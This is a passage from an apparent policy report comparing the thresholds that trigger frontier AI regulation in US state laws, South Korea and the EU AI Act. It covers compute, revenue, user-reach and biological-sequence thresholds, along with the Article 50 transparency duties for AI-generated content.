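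### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

California's SB 1047 would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute costing at least $100 million. An amendment added the cost test because critics expected cheaper computing to push more and more ordinary models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Developers of covered models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

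A cost test raises the effective compute threshold as prices fall. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would need to use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to spend $100 million. If prices halved, that would rise to about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cost test therefore exempts cheap models, including dangerous ones that have become cheap to train.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He then convened the expert group that produced the California report (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The group's work shaped SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

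| Rule | Compute test | Money test | Compute that counts | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Not specified in detail | Report training and test results to the federal government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Training compute costing $100 million | Training, with separate limits for large fine-tuning runs | Safety plan and reasonable care | Vetoed |
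| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | Similar, plus a disclosure statement and fees for large developers | 1 January 2027 |
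| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Same in the engrossed bill | Similar, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, with further conditions | None for these duties | Cumulative training compute | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | 22 January 2026 |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, combines a compute test with a revenue test. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP for a foundation model. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

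All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing those risks, and send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

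The law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that meet the revenue test. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face this penalty. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for whistleblowing, because the whistleblower provisions cover all frontier developers.

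New York originally used a different trigger, which combined 10²⁶ operations with $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original version also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. In the amendments of early 2026, lawmakers replaced these definitions with California's and dropped the distillation rule. A company can therefore use a large model to train a small one without bringing the small one under the New York law, much as it can under the Commission's guidelines.

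The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter than California's law in several other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A repeat violation can cost a large developer $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The act exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

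The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same compute and revenue tests as California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies independent audits as the main step beyond those two states. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

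### What the state tests leave open

The states count later training as well as the original run, so a developer that adds images or speech to its own model must include the compute it uses to do so. The rule is less clear when a second company does the later training. Suppose one company trains a text model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another downloads it and adds vision with 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the finished model appears to be a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and the second company has used only 2 × 10²⁵. That company could argue that the law does not cover it, while a regulator could reply that the statute expressly includes the original training run.

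The Californian and New York texts also have no specific provisions on synthetic captions, separately trained encoders or discarded samples, all of which the European Commission's guidelines cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with the same threshold could count differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in the next. For now, the shared wording reduces that risk. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical.

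None of the three laws uses modality as a trigger. Their definition of a foundation model requires broad training data, generality of output and adaptability to many tasks. A text model can meet this definition as easily as a multimodal one. A large video generator might also meet it, if "generality of output" includes a wide range of scenes.

California and New York do require a developer's transparency report to list the modalities of *output* that the model supports. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a similar item in Illinois, with text and audio as examples. The choice of output is odd from a safety point of view, because image input lets a model read a laboratory photograph or operate a computer from its screen, yet a Californian developer that adds image input does not have to list it.

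### South Korea and the federal gap

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP for every modality. To trigger the extra obligations, a system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights.

Under the decree, a foreign AI company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of several tests based on company size or user numbers. These include total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of one million daily users in the country. The duty is light, but it is a working example of a threshold based on user numbers.

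The United States has had no general federal trigger since the revocation of Executive Order 14110. Stanford University's Hoover Institution describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to override state AI rules, and a March 2026 legislative framework addressed to Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had passed a law to replace the state triggers.

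Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The executive branch is also discussing a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law. In the design that Lawfare sets out, the rules would bind all frontier developers, so somebody would still have to define "frontier developer".

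The states have prepared for federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California and New York may accept equivalent federal incident reports. Illinois must accept federal equivalents for incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard.

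### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on spending rather than on the model. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on a defined kind of AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and would also consider a test that counts only spending on compute. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

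The sample definition covers research on models trained on large and diverse data sets "of natural language or other modalities", so a company can fall under it whether it works with video or text. But the research must also have the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level. A company spending $1.2 billion on a video generator could argue that it only wants to make better films, though results like Veo 3's on mazes would give a regulator some grounds to call broader abilities foreseeable.

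The argument for this approach begins with risks that do not belong to any particular model, and that rules about a model's properties would therefore not address. A thief might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build a powerful system elsewhere. A hostile employee might sabotage the company's safety-critical systems. A company might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such failures.

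Risks can also arise from several models together. Suppose a company has removed dangerous biological knowledge from its best agent but keeps a weaker model that still has it. Each may look acceptable alone, but the agent could get the missing knowledge from the weaker model. Hundreds of small models working in parallel raise a similar problem, because each can stay below a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that it is often unclear when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to new tools, so a law that requires a report for every "new model" has to define the term. Under a developer-based law, the company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and report important decisions in between. A developer that added speech to a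 model would have to decide whether the result could do something significant that its predecessor could not, but not whether it counted as a new model.

They compare this with finance, where American regulators mostly supervise the firm, and with medicines, where regulators approve the product. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later, but a bank's products can quickly become riskier if the bank's processes fail. An AI service that hundreds of millions of people use is more like the bank, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the developer has to keep responding.

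A spending test is also easier to maintain. Only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, and their budgets change more slowly than their models. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A spending test would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its latest model. A spending test also avoids a problem with triggers based on dangerous capabilities, which give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

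These arguments are more convincing about what the duties should be than about which companies should have them. A law can use compute to select the companies and still require secure offices and staff checks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such a hybrid as a reasonable intermediate step, and SB 53 comes close to one. A single frontier model brings a company under the law, and the required framework then covers internal governance and the protection of unreleased models. However, the framework only has to cover the company's frontier models, so a small but capable model from the same developer can be left out.

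### Small and new developers

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to split the company and divide the budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, a sham split would be easy to spot. The state laws guard against this by adding up the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. An investor that provides most of the money without gaining control may not count as an affiliate.

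Honest small developers are a harder problem. Consider a company founded by experienced researchers that raises $900 million, has no customers yet, and spends $800 million in its first year. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act would presume that the model has high-impact capabilities, and all the Act's extra duties would apply once the company placed the model on the EU market. Under the state laws, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit and isn't exposed to the main penalties. Its spending would also fall below the $1 billion threshold.

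The gap can last for some time because the state test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the company has $600 million in revenue in 2027, it becomes a large developer in 2028. A laboratory that gives its models away or has a wealthy backer might never reach $500 million in revenue.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly acknowledge that if the ability to help with biological weapons spread to many cheap models, regulating a few large companies would not be adequate, though they think it would still be necessary. They say they have no very good answer for the remaining developers, and suggest investing heavily in defences.

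A lower spending threshold would cover the hypothetical start-up, but it would have to be much lower to cover everyone who can afford the compute. The hardware for a single 10²⁶ FLOP run costs far less than $1 billion. Most of the rest of a $1 billion budget goes on staff, experiments and failed attempts, and a company that learns from others' published work can avoid much of that spending.

### Choosing and combining tests

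Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start from a rule's purpose. If the purpose is to protect start-ups, an exemption based on staff or revenue makes sense. If it is to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, test results are a better guide. If it is to limit disruption from widespread use, lawmakers should consider a model's impact on society.

By that standard, SB 53's revenue test is a reasonable way to spare small companies but a weak indicator of danger. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the test also exempts smaller companies *at* the frontier from most duties.

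Much depends on whether a law requires both tests or either one. Let *C* be the compute used for a developer's largest model and *R* its annual revenue. The states impose their heavier duties only if

*C* > 10²⁶ FLOP **and** *R* > $500 million.

This excludes both the supermarket chain with its complaint-sorting model, despite its revenue, and the start-up in the previous example. If the law used "or" instead, it would cover both. Lawmakers could get closer to what they want by keeping "and" for expensive duties such as yearly audits, while requiring every frontier developer to have a basic safety framework.

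Bommasani and colleagues would not use training compute alone, partly because models in different modalities currently need very different amounts of it. A threshold chosen for language models may be too high to cover even the best image generator. American air pollution law sets different thresholds for different kinds of plant. Those in listed categories, such as chemical plants, need a permit if they can emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, while the threshold for other plants is 250 tons. The California report mentions this rule only as an example of a threshold from another field. A law could set compute thresholds by modality in the same way, but the regulator would need to know which kinds of model become dangerous at lower levels of compute.

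SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, the first by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. These factors are similar to the practical considerations in the California report. The legislature would have to pass any new threshold.

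### Counting a model's users

The AI Act lists the number of business users and end-users among its criteria for designating a model, but does not explain how to count them. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes a way to turn these criteria into a trigger. It belongs to the same Joint Research Centre series as the reports on compute and capability. A model with enough reach could qualify even if it was far behind the frontier.

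CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises how the proposal would work. Each month, providers would tell the AI Office how many people use a model through the provider's own interfaces, such as a chatbot or an image tool, and through APIs, which let other companies build the model into their products. Most companies already track such numbers. The AI Office would add up the figures and decide when a model's reach was large enough for the stricter tier. Providers with only a few thousand users would not have to report, while models that reach millions could face additional oversight.

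Adding up the figures is harder than it sounds. If *A* is the set of people who use the developer's own app and *B* the set who use the model through other companies' products, the model's reach is

|*A* ∪ *B*| = |*A*| + |*B*| − |*A* ∩ *B*|,

where the last term removes people who appear in both sets. Suppose the app has 8 million monthly users, other products have 5 million and 2 million people use both. The true reach is 11 million, but simple addition gives 13 million. The developer usually can't identify the overlap, and finding it would mean matching personal data across companies. It may not even know the 5 million, because a bank that connects the model to its customer service appears in the developer's records as one business customer.

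Users of open models are even harder to count, because people who download a model can run it on their own computers without telling anyone. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers of open models may lack information about the models' impact. A count of downloads would miss people who use someone else's copy and include people who downloaded the model but never used it.

Reach suits some modalities better than others because it counts only people who interact with the model directly. If one person uses a video generator to make a clip that ten million people watch, the model's reach grows by only one. If a company uses a voice model to phone a million people, all of them interact with it directly, but a count of registered users would miss them because none has an account. A regulator concerned about misinformation from image and video generators would need to know how widely the output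 spreads, which the developer often can't measure.

A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that are small for each person but add up. A slight political bias that changed the vote of one user in 10,000 would affect about 5,000 votes among 50 million users, but only five among 50,000. The proposal focuses on such harms, including biased answers, stereotypes and misinformation, all of which a model of ordinary ability can produce.

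The number of users is a poor guide to the severe risks that the state laws address. One competent group with access to a dangerous model is enough for a biological attack, and the group would choose the most helpful model rather than the most popular. CADE also reports that a reach trigger could bring in more providers, and that regulators would need expertise in social effects such as bias. Whether the EU wants to supervise popular but unremarkable models is partly a political question. Under such a trigger, a popular model with mediocre abilities would have to meet Article 55's security requirements, which make more sense for a model worth stealing.

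### What happens when a developer adds voice

The text model from the earlier examples has 70 billion parameters and took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its developer adds the ability to understand and produce speech by training on 200 billion audio tokens while keeping the language model frozen. At four operations per parameter per token, this adds about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the total. The voice feature is popular, and within a year the number of users and the company's revenue both double. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

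| Trigger | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, over 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | None |
| US state and South Korean tests, 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | None |
| State revenue test, over $500 million | $300 million | $600 million | Met the following year, but no duties without a frontier model |
| Sample spending test, over $1 billion | $400 million | $420 million | None |
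| EU business users, at least 10,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 | The Act presumes a high market impact, which the Commission can weigh in a designation |
| Proposed EU reach trigger | 6 million a month | 12 million a month | Depends on where the EU sets the threshold |
| South Korean daily users, one million | 600,000 | 1.2 million | The company must appoint a representative if it has no office there |

The model's scores on written capability tests would also stay about the same, since its language model has not changed. Only thresholds based on numbers of people or amounts of money would be affected, and halving the price instead of adding voice would affect them in the same way. If voice makes people more attached to the model or easier to deceive, a threshold based on user numbers would reflect the larger audience but not the greater effect on each person.

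If the company also owned a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would already be a frontier developer in the American states. If the voice feature's popularity then pushed its revenue past $500 million, the company would become a large frontier developer from the following January. It would need a safety framework for the larger model, even though it had added nothing to that model.

California would require a new transparency report if the developer then added speech output to the larger model and the change counted as a substantial modification. SB 53 leaves it to large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The new report would list speech among the model's outputs.

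## Triggers for models trained on biological sequences

Executive Order 14110 set a separate compute threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies had to report these models if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

### What the models read and produce

A biological sequence is a chain of chemical units that biologists write as letters. DNA and RNA each have four letters, while proteins have 20 common ones, one for each amino acid. A network can learn from these sequences much as a language model learns from text, by predicting the next letter or filling in hidden ones. It can then write new sequences or estimate whether a mutation is likely to damage a gene.

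Evo 2, which the Arc Institute built with NVIDIA and several universities, reads DNA one letter at a time and can process sequences of up to a million letters. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports that the model predicted the effects of many human mutations without training for that task.

ESM3 is a multimodal model that reads and generates a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure and keywords that describe its function. Hayes et al. (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, explain how they turn all of these into tokens. The user supplies part of a protein's description and the model fills in the rest. Hayes et al. used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest match in a large database.

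Other models do a single job, such as predicting a protein's shape. Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models, such as those in the ESM family, use about ten times as much training compute as the largest specialised models.

### Why the threshold was so much lower

The order, as published in the Federal Register (2023), does not explain the choice of 10²³. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. The order also commissioned research that might have supported them. The Department of Homeland Security had to report on which types of AI model might pose biological and similar risks, and the Department of Defense had to arrange a study of models trained on biological data.

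The most likely reason for the lower biology threshold is that biology models are much smaller than language models. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* put the largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3, a language model from three years earlier. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered no biology models. The totals are also hard to compare because most of a language model's training is on subjects other than biology.

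Biological tools may also pose a different danger from chatbots. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* contrasts chatbots, which might help novices, with biological tools, some of which could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. The order's definition of the models it targeted, part of which CNAS (2023) reproduces, refers to lowering barriers for non-experts, which fits chatbots better than tools for specialists.

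However, compute may be a weaker guide in biology than in language. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, concludes that the supply and quality of data limit progress more than compute does. It adds that compute might matter even less for misuse. A specialised model trained on a small set of worrying data could use far less than 10²³ FLOP, while a large model trained on harmless plant genes could use more.

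### Known models on either side of 10²³

The estimates below come from Hayes et al. for ESM3, Epoch AI for xTrimoPGLM, and Brixi et al. for Evo 1 and the larger Evo 2. The estimate for the smaller Evo 2 comes from applying the parameter method to its published size and token count.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, open version | 1.4 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 3% |
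| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 1.26 × 10²² | 13% |
| ESM3, medium | 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | 25% |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 6.5 billion | 9.4 × 10²² | 94% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 6 times |
| ESM3, largest | 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 times |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 22 times |

Small differences in counting can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. The Arc Institute calls the smaller Evo 2 a 7B model, but *C3P* (2026), a study of bacterial gene regulation, gives its true size as 6.5 billion parameters. With 2.4 trillion training tokens, the rounded size gives 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold, while the true size gives a total just below it. For the largest ESM3, the risk is miscounting tokens. Its developers had about 770 billion unique tokens but trained on 1.8 trillion, counting repeats. Using only the unique tokens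 would give less than half the real FLOP total.

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model estimated to be above the biological threshold, xTrimoPGLM. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had trained it, so an American reporting duty would have been hard to enforce against them. Epoch AI counted more than a dozen other models within a factor of ten of the threshold. The compute used for such models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, so many of their successors would soon have exceeded the threshold. But the order applied to companies, and universities produce most published biology models.

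### What "primarily" means for a mixed model

The order does not define "primarily". Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens of text and 1 trillion tokens of biological sequences. The total is

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

of which the sequences account for 3 × 10²³. They make up only 10% of the tokens, so on the natural reading the lower threshold does not apply, and the total is far below 10²⁶. The company has nothing to report. A second company that trains a model of the same size on the same sequences, and on nothing else, uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP and has to report it. Yet the first model has had just as much training on sequences and can also answer questions in English.

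Epoch AI pointed out this gap soon after the order appeared, citing Galactica, a scientific language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP on data that was mostly text but included protein and gene databases. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically uses around ten trillion tokens of training data. All 7 billion or so known protein sequences, at an assumed 300 tokens each, would make up only about a fifth of that.

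The biological share of the training data depends on how the developer splits the data into tokens. If a model is trained on 6 trillion single letters of DNA and 4 trillion text tokens, 60% of its tokens are biological. If the developer groups the DNA letters in threes, they become 2 trillion tokens and the share falls to a third. The order also leaves open how to calculate the share when one company trains a text model and another continues the training with sequences alone. Sequences are then all of the second company's data but perhaps a tenth of the data used to train the model overall.

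A regulator could avoid the word "primarily" by counting only the compute spent on sequence data. A model with *P* parameters would then reach the threshold after training on 10²³ ÷ (6*P*) tokens of sequence data. For the hypothetical mixed model, that is about 330 billion tokens. But a language model with a trillion active parameters would reach it after 17 billion, less than half the number in ESM3's training data that came from UniRef, a standard protein collection. Such a rule would cover many large language models that have learned little biology from sequences.

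### Why a biology model can escape the EU's stricter tier

The US order covered sequence models because of the type of data they were trained on, whereas in the EU data type tends to exclude them. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the AI Act should cover ESM3 but in practice does not.

Annex XIII lists biological sequences, but the Commission can apply it only to general-purpose models. ESM3 clearly meets one part of the definition of a general-purpose model, since other software can build on it. It is less clear whether ESM3 is general enough. It can generate proteins, predict their structure and annotate their function, but these tasks are all within one field, and the Act does not specify whether generality within a field is enough.

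The EU AI Act's recitals offer support both for and against treating ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model. Recital 98, on models with at least a billion parameters, supports including it. Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as examples, which suggests that lawmakers had models with broader uses in mind. Recital 110 lists help with weapons development among the systemic risks, so lawmakers were clearly worried about biology.

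The Commission's guidelines then use a test of what a model can generate to narrow the range of models covered. Qureshi and colleagues take "language" in that test to mean human language, and the Commission's stated reasons support this reading. Qureshi and colleagues also compare ESM3 to the models of physical systems that the guidelines exclude.

Qureshi and colleagues also offer a weaker supporting argument, that a model without any human language must be excluded because the guidelines exclude a model that only composes songs. But the guidelines exclude the song model because its tasks are narrow, and this doesn't settle whether ESM3's tasks are narrow too. The guidelines also call for a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could classify ESM3 as general-purpose without changing the law, though it would have to depart from its usual approach.

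The gap gives developers an incentive not to train large protein models to discuss their designs in English. Such training would make a model more likely to count as general-purpose, while leaving English out would keep it outside the rules without changing its biological abilities.

### How much hazard these models add

To show that ESM3 deserves regulation, Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each:

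*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇.

A tool that raised four of these by a fifth would roughly double the total, since 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. But if another step is nearly impossible for a particular group, the doubled total is still close to zero. The paper's ratings are subjective readings of ESM3's documentation, not test results, and the paper acknowledges that its model combines obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into a single step.

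Researchers disagree about how much current biological tools add to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues cite Peppin et al. (2025) for the view that these tools, though highly capable, are unlikely to add much, but also cite researchers who consider a significant increase highly likely. Few existing tests could settle the question.

The best direct evidence concerns training data. Before releasing the open version of ESM3, its developers removed certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. They compared it with a model trained with the same compute on data that included those sequences. The open version was substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and about as good on other proteins. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and testers who tried to generate human virus proteins with the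 model got effectively random results. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training could get around this protection. Even so, two models with the same compute and the same broad type of data can differ sharply in the ability that worries regulators. Unlike the order's threshold, a trigger based on which sequences a model has learned from would detect that difference.

In Epoch AI's database, about 30 models (2.5%) have a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those are frontier language models. About 95% of the frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest. These figures cover only what developers have documented, and Epoch AI did not examine whether the safeguards work.

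The order also called for a framework to encourage companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen customers' requests, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to require the researchers they fund to buy from companies that follow it. Such screening applies whether a customer's sequence came from Evo 2, a small unknown model or a textbook.

### The proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies, which the EU could combine:

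- The Commission could read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it.
- It could revise its guidelines to drop the language requirement, make an exception to it, or recognise generality within a specialised field.
- Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a model can enter the stricter tier without being general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which do not currently list biological AI models.

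They prefer designation together with new guidelines. Designation is quick, but the Commission would have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 can't match those models outside protein science, so the Commission would have to rely on its impact, for which there is still little evidence. Amending the Act would address the problem most directly but take the longest. Export controls would do little about misuse inside the EU.

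Dropping the guidelines' language requirement would not bring in the open version of ESM3, which anyone can download and which most concerns Qureshi and colleagues. They mistakenly put its training compute at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Hayes et al., that figure belongs to the largest version, and the open one took 2.7 × 10²¹, about one thirty-seventh of the guidelines' compute level of 10²³. Dropping the requirement would help to bring in the largest ESM3, but its developer already controls access and filters requests. The change could also bring in large weather models, unless the Commission added a test for generality within a field.

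### Language models that call biological tools

A language model can also use a biology model as a tool, sending it a request and interpreting the result. Epoch AI's database has a category for research agents that do this. The combination could matter because language models already do well on written tests of practical virology and could help less expert users operate specialised tools. Qureshi and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

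The table compares how the two sets of rules would treat such combinations if the US order were still in force, assuming that a company developed each model. The language models are fictional.

| Arrangement | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ESM3 alone | Probably outside the rules for general-purpose models | ESM3 reported |
| Language model of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that calls ESM3 | Language model presumed to be in the stricter tier, ESM3 still outside | ESM3 reported, language model not |
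| Language model of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that calls ESM3 | Language model in the stricter tier only if it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it | ESM3 reported, language model not |
| Single model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 10% sequences | Same as above, with biological sequences as one criterion for designation | Not reported |

EU rules can apply to a language model that has learned biology, while the order could cover a model trained only on biological data. Tool use is relevant to both an EU provider's risk assessment and the Commission's designations, but testing a language model without its attached biology model could miss most of the ability the attachment adds.

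Connecting a language model to ESM3 does not combine their compute totals, just as a language model and a separate image generator are counted separately. If another company connects the language model to ESM3, it has not trained anything, and the extra duties remain with the language model's provider, who may not know about the connection. ESM3's developer still has no duty under the stricter tier.

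### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both the biological threshold and the general one. Evo 2 appeared the following month. That November, an order from the White House (2025) set up the Genesis Mission, which puts the Department of Energy in charge of using AI to speed up scientific discovery. The mission promotes scientific models but does not replace the reporting rule.

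California, New York and Illinois adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but not the lower one for models trained on biological sequences. A company could now train a model purely on DNA with 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the compute used for the larger Evo 2, and stay below all three states' thresholds. The same model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the presumption of systemic risk would apply only if the model counted as general-purpose.

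## Duties triggered by the type of content a system reads or produces

A small voice-cloning program with a few thousand users would fall below every compute, capability, revenue and reach threshold described so far. The AI Act still regulates it because Article 50 imposes duties based on what a system produces or how people use it. These duties apply to AI systems, meaning finished products with an interface, not to the models inside them.

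### The four transparency duties

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. It imposes four duties, two on the system's provider and two on the deployer, a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties.

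| Paragraph | System or content | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Ensure that people know they are dealing with AI |
| 50(2) | Systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
| 50(3) | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to the system |
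| 50(4) | Deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose the use of AI |

One product can trigger several of these duties. A chatbot that draws pictures has to mark them as AI-generated and identify itself as AI, unless it is already obvious that it is one. If an advertising agency uses the chatbot to fake a photograph of a celebrity, the agency also has to disclose that the photograph is AI-generated.

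Providers need to mark only audio, images, video, text and combinations of these. If a video has sound, the provider must mark both the picture and the sound. The Commission counts virtual reality as video. It defines text as characters or numbers that people can read for meaning, and excludes source code, single words, image captions, a model's intermediate reasoning and messages that pass only between machines.

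These exclusions make sense for a rule against deception, but they also exempt some of the outputs that matter most for severe risks. Malicious code needs no mark, and a generated DNA sequence probably doesn't either, since people can't read it the way they read ordinary text.

A provider can mark content with a watermark (a pattern in the pixels, sound or wording that software can recognise), metadata (information attached to the file), or both. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and the provider must give people who encounter the content a way to check for them. The European Commission wants detection tools to follow public standards and ideally run on the user's own device. Until such standards exist for watermarks, a provider can offer its own tool if it works with other providers' tools. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially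 alter the user's material, are exempt from marking.

The disclosure duty in Article 50(4) is less strict for text than for other modalities. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, summarises the guidelines' definition of a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and would falsely appear real. Covington, another law firm, noted that under the draft guidelines the maker's intention to deceive is irrelevant. Artistic and satirical works still need a disclosure, but a lighter one.

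AI-generated text needs a disclosure only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, and it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor has checked it and the paper takes responsibility for it, but it must label a realistic AI-generated photograph of the event the article describes.

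### The timetable and the code of practice

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act to give some providers more time to mark their output. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed 2 February 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Newer systems had to comply from the start, and the amendments did not postpone the other three duties.

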